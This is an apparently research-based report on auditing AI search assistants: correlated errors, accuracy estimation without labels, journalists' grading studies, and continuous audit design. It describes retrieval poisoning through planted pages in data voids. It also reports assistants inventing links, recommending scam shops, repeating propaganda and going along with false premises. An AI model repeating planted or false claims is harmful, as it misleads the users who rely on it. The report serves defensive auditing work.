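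This comparison used probes, which require access to a model's internals, so an auditor could not repeat it on ChatGPT. An auditor could still use a downloadable model to decide which agreed claims to check. Of the 10% of agreed claims for which the probes gave the least decisive results, 23% were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall. The researchers' more elaborate detectors, trained on examples of false agreement, worked well on familiar datasets but much less well on new ones.

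### Other evidence that models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

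Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, as did accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for an audit of leading assistants, which tend to use the most accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

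*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a smaller comparison that supports the same conclusion. It used 46 graduate-level science questions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models had all answered. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Chance would have produced about five matches, allowing for each model's preference for certain option letters. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance. All four models missed the same six questions, though the answer key may have been wrong for at least one of them.

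Repeating the questions would not have exposed many of these errors, because the models tended to give the same wrong answer each time. In Ding's larger experiment, GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

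Shared errors can make a majority vote worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so weaker models can outvote a stronger one by making the same plausible mistake. The vote also scored lower because Gemini's answer counted no more than that of a model that was right 57.7% of the time.

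### Adding more assistants

Adding a third or an eighth assistant can help, but correlations between pairs don't show how much. Suppose three assistants each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on two questions. If those are the same two questions for every pair, all three assistants fail together twice. If they are a different two for each pair, at least one assistant is right on every question. The correlation between each pair is 0.11 in both cases.

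Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measures β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or another method, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. For an audit, β is an upper limit on the share of questions where all the assistants give the same wrong answer. The actual share may be smaller because the assistants can give different wrong answers.

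Chen models shared failure by supposing that a fraction π of questions defeats every model, and that the models err independently at a rate α₀ on the rest. With m models,

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ.

A question could mislead every assistant if it falls in a data void where the only relevant page was planted. Suppose that every assistant gets the same 1% of an auditor's questions wrong, and that each independently gets 4% of the rest wrong. Two assistants will both be wrong on 1.16% of questions. Eight will all be wrong on 1.00%, and using a hundred would not noticeably lower that rate. If all errors were independent, eight assistants with the same individual accuracy would all be wrong on about one question in 27 billion.

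In Chen's main test, 67 AI models attempted 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). The estimate is rough because there were so few of these shared failures (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% to 2.3% of the problems.

The form of the question had a large effect on how often every model failed. Chen compared multiple-choice and free-text answers to 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model got each multiple-choice question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, ten of the questions (12.7%) had no correct answer from any model. With four options, at least one model will often guess correctly. Users usually ask assistants for free text, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all assistants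 are wrong. These tests may also overstate how often the wrong answers match, because free text allows many more wrong answers.

### What disagreement still exposes

Comparison can still be useful when errors are correlated. Six of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure in the million tests. Their result is a much stronger warning against relying on two or three versions than against comparing many.

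The same is true of the questions on Colombian law. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, so only five questions could have produced a unanimous wrong answer. A vote often fails when the correct model is in the minority, but one disagreeing model is enough to raise an alarm. That rule would have flagged many questions. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and were split between right and wrong answers on another 205, so the auditor would have had to review at least two thirds of the test to find nearly every error.

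A recent programming experiment suggests that variety helps even when errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs calculated the wrong kind of circle in the same part of the problem. Still, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times.

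Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure was below 30%. Using different models therefore made failures somewhat more independent, though much less than the number of models might suggest.

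### From models to assistants that search

The studies of false agreement, multiple-choice errors and voting all tested models without live search. Applying their numbers to ChatGPT or Perplexity is an inference, because search could raise or lower them.

Search can remove errors that models share from training. Some of the Colombian questions that nearly every model missed concerned a recent court ruling or a document that the researchers had not supplied, and an assistant might have found it online. Using different search systems may also make assistants' errors more independent, since assistants rarely cite the same pages. But different pages can copy the same false figure, and a single planted page in a data void can mislead assistants whose models would otherwise have made different mistakes.

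Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, provide some evidence from models that do search. They collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its own live web search, then gave Luna and six configurations of downloadable models identical sets of saved search results.

In one live test, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It had searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website. Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of its live tests. With the saved results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

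The failures also tended to recur on the same questions. For seven of the nine types of failure that Walters and colleagues examined, the odds of a failure with the saved results were 1.8 to 6.5 times as high on questions that Luna had failed in live use. Assistants that search can therefore share errors too, though this experiment gave every model the same results and so removed any benefit from different search systems.

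Giving a model the right page did not always correct what it had learned. In a test on sports claims, Gemma 4 accepted the outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the page was in its prompt. Qwen3-8B made 16 errors in 49 cases when it had to find the page, and still made 8 when the page was in its prompt. Two assistants could therefore retrieve the council's new notice about Ostrey Bridge and still give the old limit.

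None of these experiments measured false agreement among several live assistants, each using its own search. An auditor who wants that figure for ChatGPT and Gemini has to check a sample of the answers they agree on.

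## Estimating error rates with few or no labels

Checking the answers that assistants agree on takes time because a person has to label each one, which means judging it independently of the assistants being compared. Statisticians have developed ways to avoid this work by estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement. These methods work well when the assistants' errors are independent but can fail badly when assistants rely on the same bad page.

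### Accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "May a 12-tonne lorry cross Ostrey Bridge?" Call their accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃. On a yes-or-no question, two assistants agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, ChatGPT and Gemini therefore agree at the rate

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

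Let b = 2a − 1 measure an assistant's advantage over guessing, so that b is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect accuracy. Write c₁₂ for 2A₁₂ − 1. The equation then simplifies to

c₁₂ = b₁b₂,

and the other two pairs give c₁₃ = b₁b₃ and c₂₃ = b₂b₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves b₁², so

b₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃).

Say ChatGPT agrees with Gemini on 74% of the questions and with Perplexity on 66%, while Gemini and Perplexity agree on 62%. The three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

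b₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

and ChatGPT's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Gemini and 70% for Perplexity, and nobody has looked up a single answer.

The auditor has to assume that the assistants do better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. The method also needs at least three assistants, since two give only one equation for two unknowns. The estimates are sensitive to sampling error, and with 1,000 questions an agreement rate can easily be off by two percentage points. If Gemini and Perplexity had agreed on 60% of the questions instead of 62%, the estimate for ChatGPT would have been 94%.

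### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents an algorithm for estimating how often doctors misjudge patients whose true condition is unknown. Its example uses several anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic. The algorithm allows for more than two possible answers and for observers who make one kind of mistake more often than another. An auditor could apply it to yes-or-no questions as follows.

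1. Start with the votes. If three of four assistants say yes, give yes a probability of 75%.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth, and calculate how often each assistant says yes when the answer is yes and when it is no. Calculate the overall share of yes answers too.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of yes for every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

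Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If p_j is the overall share of questions whose true answer is j, and π_k(r | j) is how often assistant k responds r when the truth is j, then

P(j | all responses) ∝ p_j × π₁(r₁ | j) × π₂(r₂ | j) × …

Suppose the algorithm has estimated that one assistant is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, and that yes and no are equally common. If the most accurate assistant says yes and the other two say no, the odds in favour of yes are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 4 to 1. The algorithm therefore gives yes a probability of 80%, even though two of the three assistants said no. This kind of weighting might have helped on the questions about Colombian law, where weaker models outvoted Gemini.

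Multiplying the rates in step 3 is correct only if the assistants err independently once the true answer is fixed. The algorithm also treats each assistant's error rates as the same for every question, whether about a famous bridge or an obscure one. Search assistants violate both assumptions.

### When a wrong majority looks accurate

Now suppose that ChatGPT and Gemini are each right 80% of the time, and Perplexity 90%. Perplexity's errors are independent of the others', but ChatGPT and Gemini share some of theirs because they retrieve the same bad pages. The table shows what the three-assistant formula gives for the resulting agreement rates. The true accuracies are the same in every row.

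| Correlation between ChatGPT's and Gemini's errors | ChatGPT and Gemini agree | Estimated accuracy of each | Estimated accuracy of Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.19 | 74% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 91% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 74% |

When ChatGPT and Gemini make the same mistake and Perplexity is right, the formula raises the accuracy estimates for ChatGPT and Gemini and lowers Perplexity's. A correlation of only 0.19 is enough to hide Perplexity's lead. Gorbett and colleagues found higher average correlations for probes on pairs of bare models.

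The estimates in the last row reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so the answers alone don't reveal a problem, but a few labels would. If ChatGPT is really right 80% of the time, the chance that 20 randomly chosen answers are all correct is about 1%, so an auditor who checked them would almost certainly find an error and could reject the estimate of 100%.

### Allowing for dependent errors

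Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, begin with an equation that holds whether or not errors are independent. If e₁ and e₂ are two systems' error rates on yes-or-no questions, and e₁₂ is the share of questions that both get wrong, then

A₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

Each pair now adds an unknown, so many combinations of error rates fit the same agreement rates. Their method selects the combination in which shared errors are as close as possible to the number expected by chance. On two real datasets, its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. It would fail on the last row of the table, where it would select the wrong accuracies of 100%, 100% and 74% because they require no shared errors.

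Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, look for groups of systems that err together. A simplified version of their test needs four assistants. If all four err independently, then

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃,

because each product equals b₁b₂b₃b₄. Take the row with a correlation of 0.5, and add Claude with an accuracy of 70% and independent errors. The product that pairs ChatGPT with Gemini and Perplexity with Claude is 0.22, while the other two products are both 0.12. Either ChatGPT and Gemini share errors or Perplexity and Claude do, and a fifth assistant could settle which. The auditor can then leave Gemini out. The formula applied to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude gives the correct 80%, 90% and 70%.

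The test works only if some assistants are outside the group. Suppose planted pages make all four assistants wrong on the same 10% of questions, and each independently gets 90% of the rest right. Each assistant's true accuracy is 81%. Every pair agrees equally often, so all three products match, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91% for each assistant. Looking at all four answers together hardly helps, because the assistants are unanimous on 69.1% of questions, and four independent assistants with 91% accuracy would be unanimous on 68.9%.

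### Detecting copied sources

Websites can also be the voters. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) estimates which sites copy from others by comparing the facts they publish. Independent sites will often give the same true weight limit, since there is only one, but seldom the same false one, so a shared false limit suggests copying.

Say two sites each give the wrong limit for 20% of bridges, and every bridge has ten equally plausible wrong limits. If one site copies from the other, it copies 80% of its figures and finds the rest independently.

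| The two sites give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true limit | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same false limit | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different limits | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared false limit is therefore as much evidence of copying as about 20 shared true ones. Using this difference requires knowing which limits are false, so the method starts with a guess. It then estimates the copying and each site's accuracy, gives copied figures less weight, and revises the guess. Dong and colleagues tested the approach on book listings from 877 online bookstores.

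If three sites have copied the 18-tonne figure from the travel site, the method may at first treat 18 tonnes as true. It can still correct this if the same sites share errors about other bridges that independent sites contradict. If each site has only one page about bridges, which is likely in a data void, the method has almost no data for detecting the copying. The auditor would then have to trace the figure through links, dates and wording.

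### Journalists' grades

Organisations that compare live assistants have mostly had people label the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, mostly in translation, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers with the assistants' names removed, checking accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting.

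Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one with a material effect, such as an error that could mislead a reader. When smaller problems were included, 81% had at least one issue.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
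| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual error. Its sourcing figure includes answers that gave no direct source. An auditor who labelled only factual accuracy would have ranked Gemini first of the four.

The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible and lifted any blocks that kept AI crawlers off their sites, so ordinary users would have received somewhat different answers. Project teams also rechecked every significant issue that a journalist reported. This helps remove mistaken criticisms but is a poor way to find errors the journalist missed.

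The questions varied greatly in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A single error rate for each assistant, as in Dawid and Skene's model, would describe neither question well.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. For the more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them by hand. The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

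### Known falsehoods

An auditor can save work by asking about false claims that fact-checkers have already investigated. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment the broadcaster ran in July with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

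NPR counted an answer as a successful debunking only if it began with a direct correction, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Six chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time, and all six corrected the question about the monastery. The rule excluded answers like one from Meta AI, which attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the magazine *Le Point* and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph.

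The summaries above search results did less well. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. However, Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the queries, while Google showed one for all but three. Their failure rates therefore come from different sets of queries, and Bing's might have been higher or lower if it had answered them all.

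NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots with ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones. Across both languages, ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 13%, and DeepSeek had the highest, at 40%, followed by Mistral and You.com at 38%.

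With two ordinary prompts per claim in each language, each chatbot's rate comes from only 40 answers. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 26% for ChatGPT and 26% to 55% for DeepSeek, so the difference between them is probably real. DeepSeek and Mistral differ by only one answer. These intervals are too narrow, because a chatbot that repeats a claim in one answer will often repeat it in the next.

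The measured error rate also depends heavily on which claims are tested. In the same audit, the chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate across ten AI tools rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. If the later claims were harder to check, some of that rise is due to the claims rather than the tools.

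Asking assistants about known falsehoods can show how often a majority of them is wrong. In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran, and six repeated this false claim as fact. In another NewsGuard test, which Euronews (2025) reported, six chatbots from different companies repeated a fabricated news report about a Moldovan politician. Several linked to sites in the same Russian network, which suggests that their mistakes had a common source.

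Full Fact has published a more detailed list. From February 2026, its reporters asked five models about claims they were checking, shortly before publishing each article. They found 39 major errors in five months, 33 of them before publication. In 17 of those 33 cases, the list names more than one model as wrong. In six, at least three of the five gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have accepted it. For example, four models said an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was real.

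Three of the five were Gemini models, which probably makes the majorities less surprising. Full Fact also used APIs. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website later debunked the same claims. The list can't provide an error rate because Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked.

### Answers known by construction

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on queries whose correct answers it already knew, which avoided the need for fact-checking. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three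 results, so the test was not unreasonably hard.

The tools were generally bad at declining to answer when they couldn't find the article, and some invented links or cited copies on other sites. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. These products are now old, but an auditor can still use the method with fresh articles. It measures whether an assistant can identify a source, not whether it can recognise an unreliable one.

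Automation can produce far more questions of this kind. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated over 22,000 question-answer pairs from British government pages and used them to compare 11 models. Errors in the pages or in the software that turns them into questions can carry over into the answer key, so an auditor should check a sample of it by hand.

A false premise can also serve as a label. The consumer group Which? asked five assistants how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an Isa, a British tax-free savings account, when the allowance was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, while ChatGPT and Copilot advised on investing the full £25,000. One well-chosen question can reveal a fault, but it is weak evidence of an assistant's overall accuracy. Meta AI came last in the wider test with 55%, behind ChatGPT with 64% and Copilot with 68%, according to scores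 reported by TechRound.

### Labelling the sites

The fourth approach is to label websites and apply each label to every answer that shows the site. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study of this kind by the vendor Podqi. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands, and looked for sites that impersonated real shops, posed as defunct ones or sold knock-offs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

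When an answer showed a risky site, the assistant recommended shopping there in 57% of cases, listed it without comment in 34%, and warned the shopper away in 9%. Podqi is a commercial vendor, so an independent group should repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact rates.

Podqi ranks these three assistants in the reverse order of the EBU. Significant issues on news were most common with Gemini and least common with Perplexity, while risky shops were most common with Perplexity and least common with Gemini. The studies took place at different times and measured different things. An auditor who wants to know which assistant is most likely to send customers to a fake airline number needs to collect labels on that kind of question.

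### Using markers to test the audit

Auditors can also use labels to measure the audit itself. In 1972 the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed adding known bugs to a program and counting how many the testers found. Auditors can similarly publish harmless pages with known errors and count how many they catch.

1. Write pages about invented subjects that nobody could act on, and put markers in each one.
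2. Add questions about those subjects to the query panel without telling the reviewers which ones they are.
3. Search every answer for the markers, to find out which pages got through.
4. Calculate the share of those pages for which the audit raised an alarm and a reviewer identified the planted claim.

Suppose the auditor publishes 60 pages, and claims from 40 of them appear in at least one assistant's answers. The audit catches 30 of the 40, so its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. The other 20 pages do not count as misses, because no assistant repeated their claims.

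If every assistant repeated the marker in six of the ten misses, the panel may need an assistant with a different search system. If the differences stayed within the noise floor in the other four, the auditor should run each question more times.

The 75% applies to real attacks only if they resemble the test pages. An auditor should not plant a false phone number for a real airline, so the test pages will mostly concern subjects with no competing coverage. Attackers, however, can target famous brands and tune their pages to popular searches. The auditor should cover many subjects, because the success of planted posts varied widely by subject in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The invented claims have to be harmless, since some assistants may keep citing the pages after the auditor deletes them.

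### Checking answers that raised no alarm

Test pages don't measure how many old figures or common misconceptions the audit misses. To find out, the auditor has to check a random sample of the questions the audit didn't flag.

Suppose a panel has 10,000 questions. The audit raises 600 alarms, and reviewers confirm that 90 of them involve a wrong answer. That leaves 9,400 questions. The auditor picks 400 of these at random, checks each answer against original sources, and finds two wrong ones. The estimated number of misses is

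9,400 × 2/400 = 47,

and the estimated detection rate is

90 / (90 + 47) = 66%.

Without the sample, the auditor would know only that 15% of the alarms were real, which reveals nothing about misses.

Two errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 6 to 168, so the detection rate could be between 35% and 94%. Even if the sample had contained no errors, the upper limit would be about 0.75%, or 70 questions. To estimate the number missed to within about 50%, the auditor would need to find around 16 errors. That would take 3,200 checks, or more than 530 hours at ten minutes each.

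Choosing the sample more carefully can reduce the amount of checking needed. The auditor might check one in five answers that depend on a single obscure page and one in 40 of the others. Each error found in the first group then counts as five in the estimate, and each error found in the second counts as 40. This makes the estimate more precise if most misses are in the first group. The auditor still can't skip the second group, because even a low error rate among thousands of ordinary answers could account for most of the misses.

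The reviewers can be wrong too. If the travel site has the only page about Ostrey Bridge, a reviewer who searches the web will find its figure of 18 tonnes and may mark the answer correct. The label then has the same source as the error, and the audit's detection rate looks better than it is. For questions like this, the reviewer should phone the council.

### No end-to-end detection rate yet

The most useful figure would be the share of planted claims in live assistants' answers that a comparison flags and a reviewer confirms. No published study appears to report it. Liu and colleagues tracked planted pages on live assistants but did not test whether comparing the answers would have flagged a problem. Goel and colleagues tested a flagging method against human labels, but on models without web search. NewsGuard has labels for answers from many live chatbots, but its published results give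 failure rates, not the share of failures that comparison would have caught.

No case on Full Fact's list has all five models marked as wrong, so a rule that flagged any disagreement could have caught all 33 errors found before publication, provided that at least one other model gave a different answer each time. But the list leaves out questions on which no model made a major error, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the rule would have raised.

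Multiplying results from separate experiments would not fill the gap. Suppose assistants disagree on 80% of planted claims, the matching software catches 83% of contradictions, and reviewers confirm 90% of real alarms. The product, 60%, is valid only if each rate was measured on the cases that passed the previous step. If planted claims usually change a single digit, and the software often classifies such changes as unimportant, the true rate could be far lower.

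## Running the audit continuously

A single round of questions shows how the assistants behaved that week. A month later, OpenAI may have changed the model behind ChatGPT, and the council may have lifted the limit on Ostrey Bridge. To catch planted pages while people are still reading their claims, an auditor has to repeat the questions on a schedule and have someone ready to respond to alarms. No organisation appears to run such an audit yet, so much of the design below is a proposal based on measurements that researchers made for other purposes.

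### Choosing the questions and the assistants

With a panel of 500 questions, for example, the auditor could keep 250 the same in every round, keep another 150 secret and replace them gradually, and write 100 new ones each round.

The unchanging questions show trends. NewsGuard's yearly rates are hard to compare because the later claims may have been harder to check. Keeping the questions the same avoids that problem, as long as the auditor updates the reference answers when the facts change. The auditor should also report results separately for each type of question. Liu and colleagues divided their 120 questions equally among product recommendations, technical documentation, news, and experience or opinion. On technical questions, 81% of Qwen's citations came from just 20 domains, compared with 55% on news questions.

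Comparing an assistant's failure rates on the secret and published questions can show whether a company has tuned it to the published ones. Liu and colleagues put their whole list online, which lets others repeat the study but would also let a company prepare for it. The auditor should write one large pool of questions and divide it at random, so that the public and secret groups are equally hard. Suppose an assistant fails on 12% of both groups in January, and by June fails on 4% of the public questions and 11% of the secret ones. With 250 public and 150 secret questions, chance would seldom produce a gap that large, so the company has probably improved the assistant's answers to the public questions without improving the assistant overall. A company can log a secret question as soon as the auditor sends it, so the auditor should replace about a quarter of the secret questions every month.

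The new questions cover breaking news and possible data voids, such as a suddenly popular phrase that returns few good pages. False claims about recent events were the most successful in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, and nobody can write questions about such events in advance.

Some questions should come from real users, because researchers tend to write questions with unusually stable answers. To find suitable ones, *Ask Again* screened 3.2 million prompts from two existing collections, reviewed 225 by hand and kept 150.

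The auditor should also choose assistants that read different parts of the web. In the March survey by Liu and colleagues, Google AI and Grok shared eight of their ten most-cited domains, so adding Grok to a panel that already has Google AI may reveal little. The auditor should consider ownership too, because Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from sites linked to its owner, ByteDance, about 13 times those sites' share of citations on other assistants.

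### Collecting and storing the answers

The consumer website is the better default, because most people use it and its answers differ from the API's. Encarnación and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website lists additional sources in a side panel and that the API does not return them. The API is still useful as a second channel where it shows the assistant's searches.

They collected the website's answers without logging in, using automated browsers, pauses between requests and rotating network addresses. Staying logged out avoids saved memories, but it tests only the model that the company gives to logged-out visitors. An auditor who also wants to cover paying customers needs new paid accounts with personalisation switched off.

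*Ask Again* used Bright Data, a commercial data-collection company, to send its requests and set the location to Germany or the United States. Only 653 of 60,000 requests failed, but the researchers could not tell whether the answers varied because of the assistants or the collection service. An auditor who uses such a service should send some of the same questions by hand as a check.

For each answer, the auditor should store the following.

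| Record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Full answer, screenshot and suggested follow-up questions | A claim may appear outside the main text |
| All links, including those in side panels | The supporting page may not be beside the claim |
| A copy of each cited page, made the same day | The page may change or disappear |
| Time, location, device, account type and interface | Any of these can explain a difference |
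| Model label and recent changelog entries | The company may have updated the product |
| Failed requests and refusals | They are different from "nothing found" |

The page copies are essential because Doubao still cited some of the planted articles up to four days after Liu and colleagues deleted them. A reviewer who followed those links would have found nothing to check.

A good archive also helps when a company disputes a finding. OpenAI closed the report about planted phone numbers as "not reproducible". An auditor can answer that objection by showing that a false number appeared in six of eight stored runs. To prove that nobody has edited the files since, the auditor can calculate a hash (a short code that changes if the file does) and deposit it with an outside body on the day of collection.

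### How often to ask

Comparison exposes a planted claim only after one assistant has adopted it and before all of them have. Let W be the length of that period and Δ the time between rounds. If the period starts at a random point between two rounds, the chance that at least one round falls inside it is

min(1, W/Δ).

Of the eight assistants that cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the fastest did so after about 24 hours and the slowest after more than five days, so W was at least four days. If W is exactly four days, the formula gives these results.

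| Time between rounds | Chance of at least one round | Chance of at least two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 57% | 0% |
| 3 days | 100% | 33% |
| 2 days | 100% | 100% |

The alarm rule requires a second test on a later day, so two days is the longest interval that guarantees both tests. The right interval depends on the panel. ChatGPT and Wenxin both built up their citations over days three to five, so a panel of just those two might disagree for only a few hours. Adding Doubao, which cited the concept on the first day, would give an earlier warning, and adding DeepSeek, which never cited it, would keep the disagreement visible indefinitely.

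An audit round within the period can still miss the claim, because assistants don't repeat it in every answer. After ChatGPT first cited the planted articles, 10% of its answers contained a marker. If its answers are independent, the chance of seeing at least one marker is 19% with two runs and 57% with eight.

Two days between checks is too long for breaking news. In the purchased campaign that Liu and colleagues studied, Doubao repeated the planted claims within about an hour of publication. The auditor might ask about a breaking story immediately, again after six, 24 and 48 hours, and then every two days for two weeks. Questions about support numbers and other subjects where a wrong answer does immediate harm also need to run every two days. The rest of the panel can run weekly.

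### The cost of a round

Suppose the auditor asks all 500 questions in four wordings, eight times each, on eight assistants. One round produces

500 × 4 × 8 × 8 = 128,000 responses.

*Ask Again* collected its 60,000 responses in four days. At that pace, a round would take eight and a half days, so a weekly audit would start each round before finishing the last. At an assumed five cents per response, a year of weekly rounds would cost about $333,000, excluding human review. If each answer made ten claims, the software would also have to compare a claim with an answer nearly nine million times per round.

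Most of this effort would go to questions where nothing is wrong. Two-stage sampling reduces the effort by asking every question a few times and then studying only some of them in full.

1. Ask each question twice on every assistant, using a different wording each time.
2. Select the questions on which an assistant contradicts the others or depends on a single obscure page.
3. Add a few unselected questions at random, to estimate what the first stage misses.
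4. Ask all the chosen questions again in four wordings, eight times each.

If Q is the number of questions, A the number of assistants, r₁ the number of first-stage runs and s the share of questions that go on to the second stage, the total is

Q × A × (r₁ + s × 4 × 8).

If the first stage selects 50 questions and the auditor adds 25 at random, s is 15% and the total is 500 × 8 × (2 + 4.8) = 27,200 responses, a saving of 79%. If s is 30%, the total rises to 46,400. A panel with many open-ended recommendation questions could reach 30%, because two runs of the same assistant often produce different lists.

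Running each question only twice in the first stage saves runs but misses more intermittent errors. If one assistant gives a false figure in 20% of its answers, two runs have a 36% chance of including it, compared with 83% for eight runs. Four weekly rounds of two runs also reach 83%, but a month after the claim first appeared. Questions where a wrong answer could cause immediate harm should therefore get more first-stage runs.

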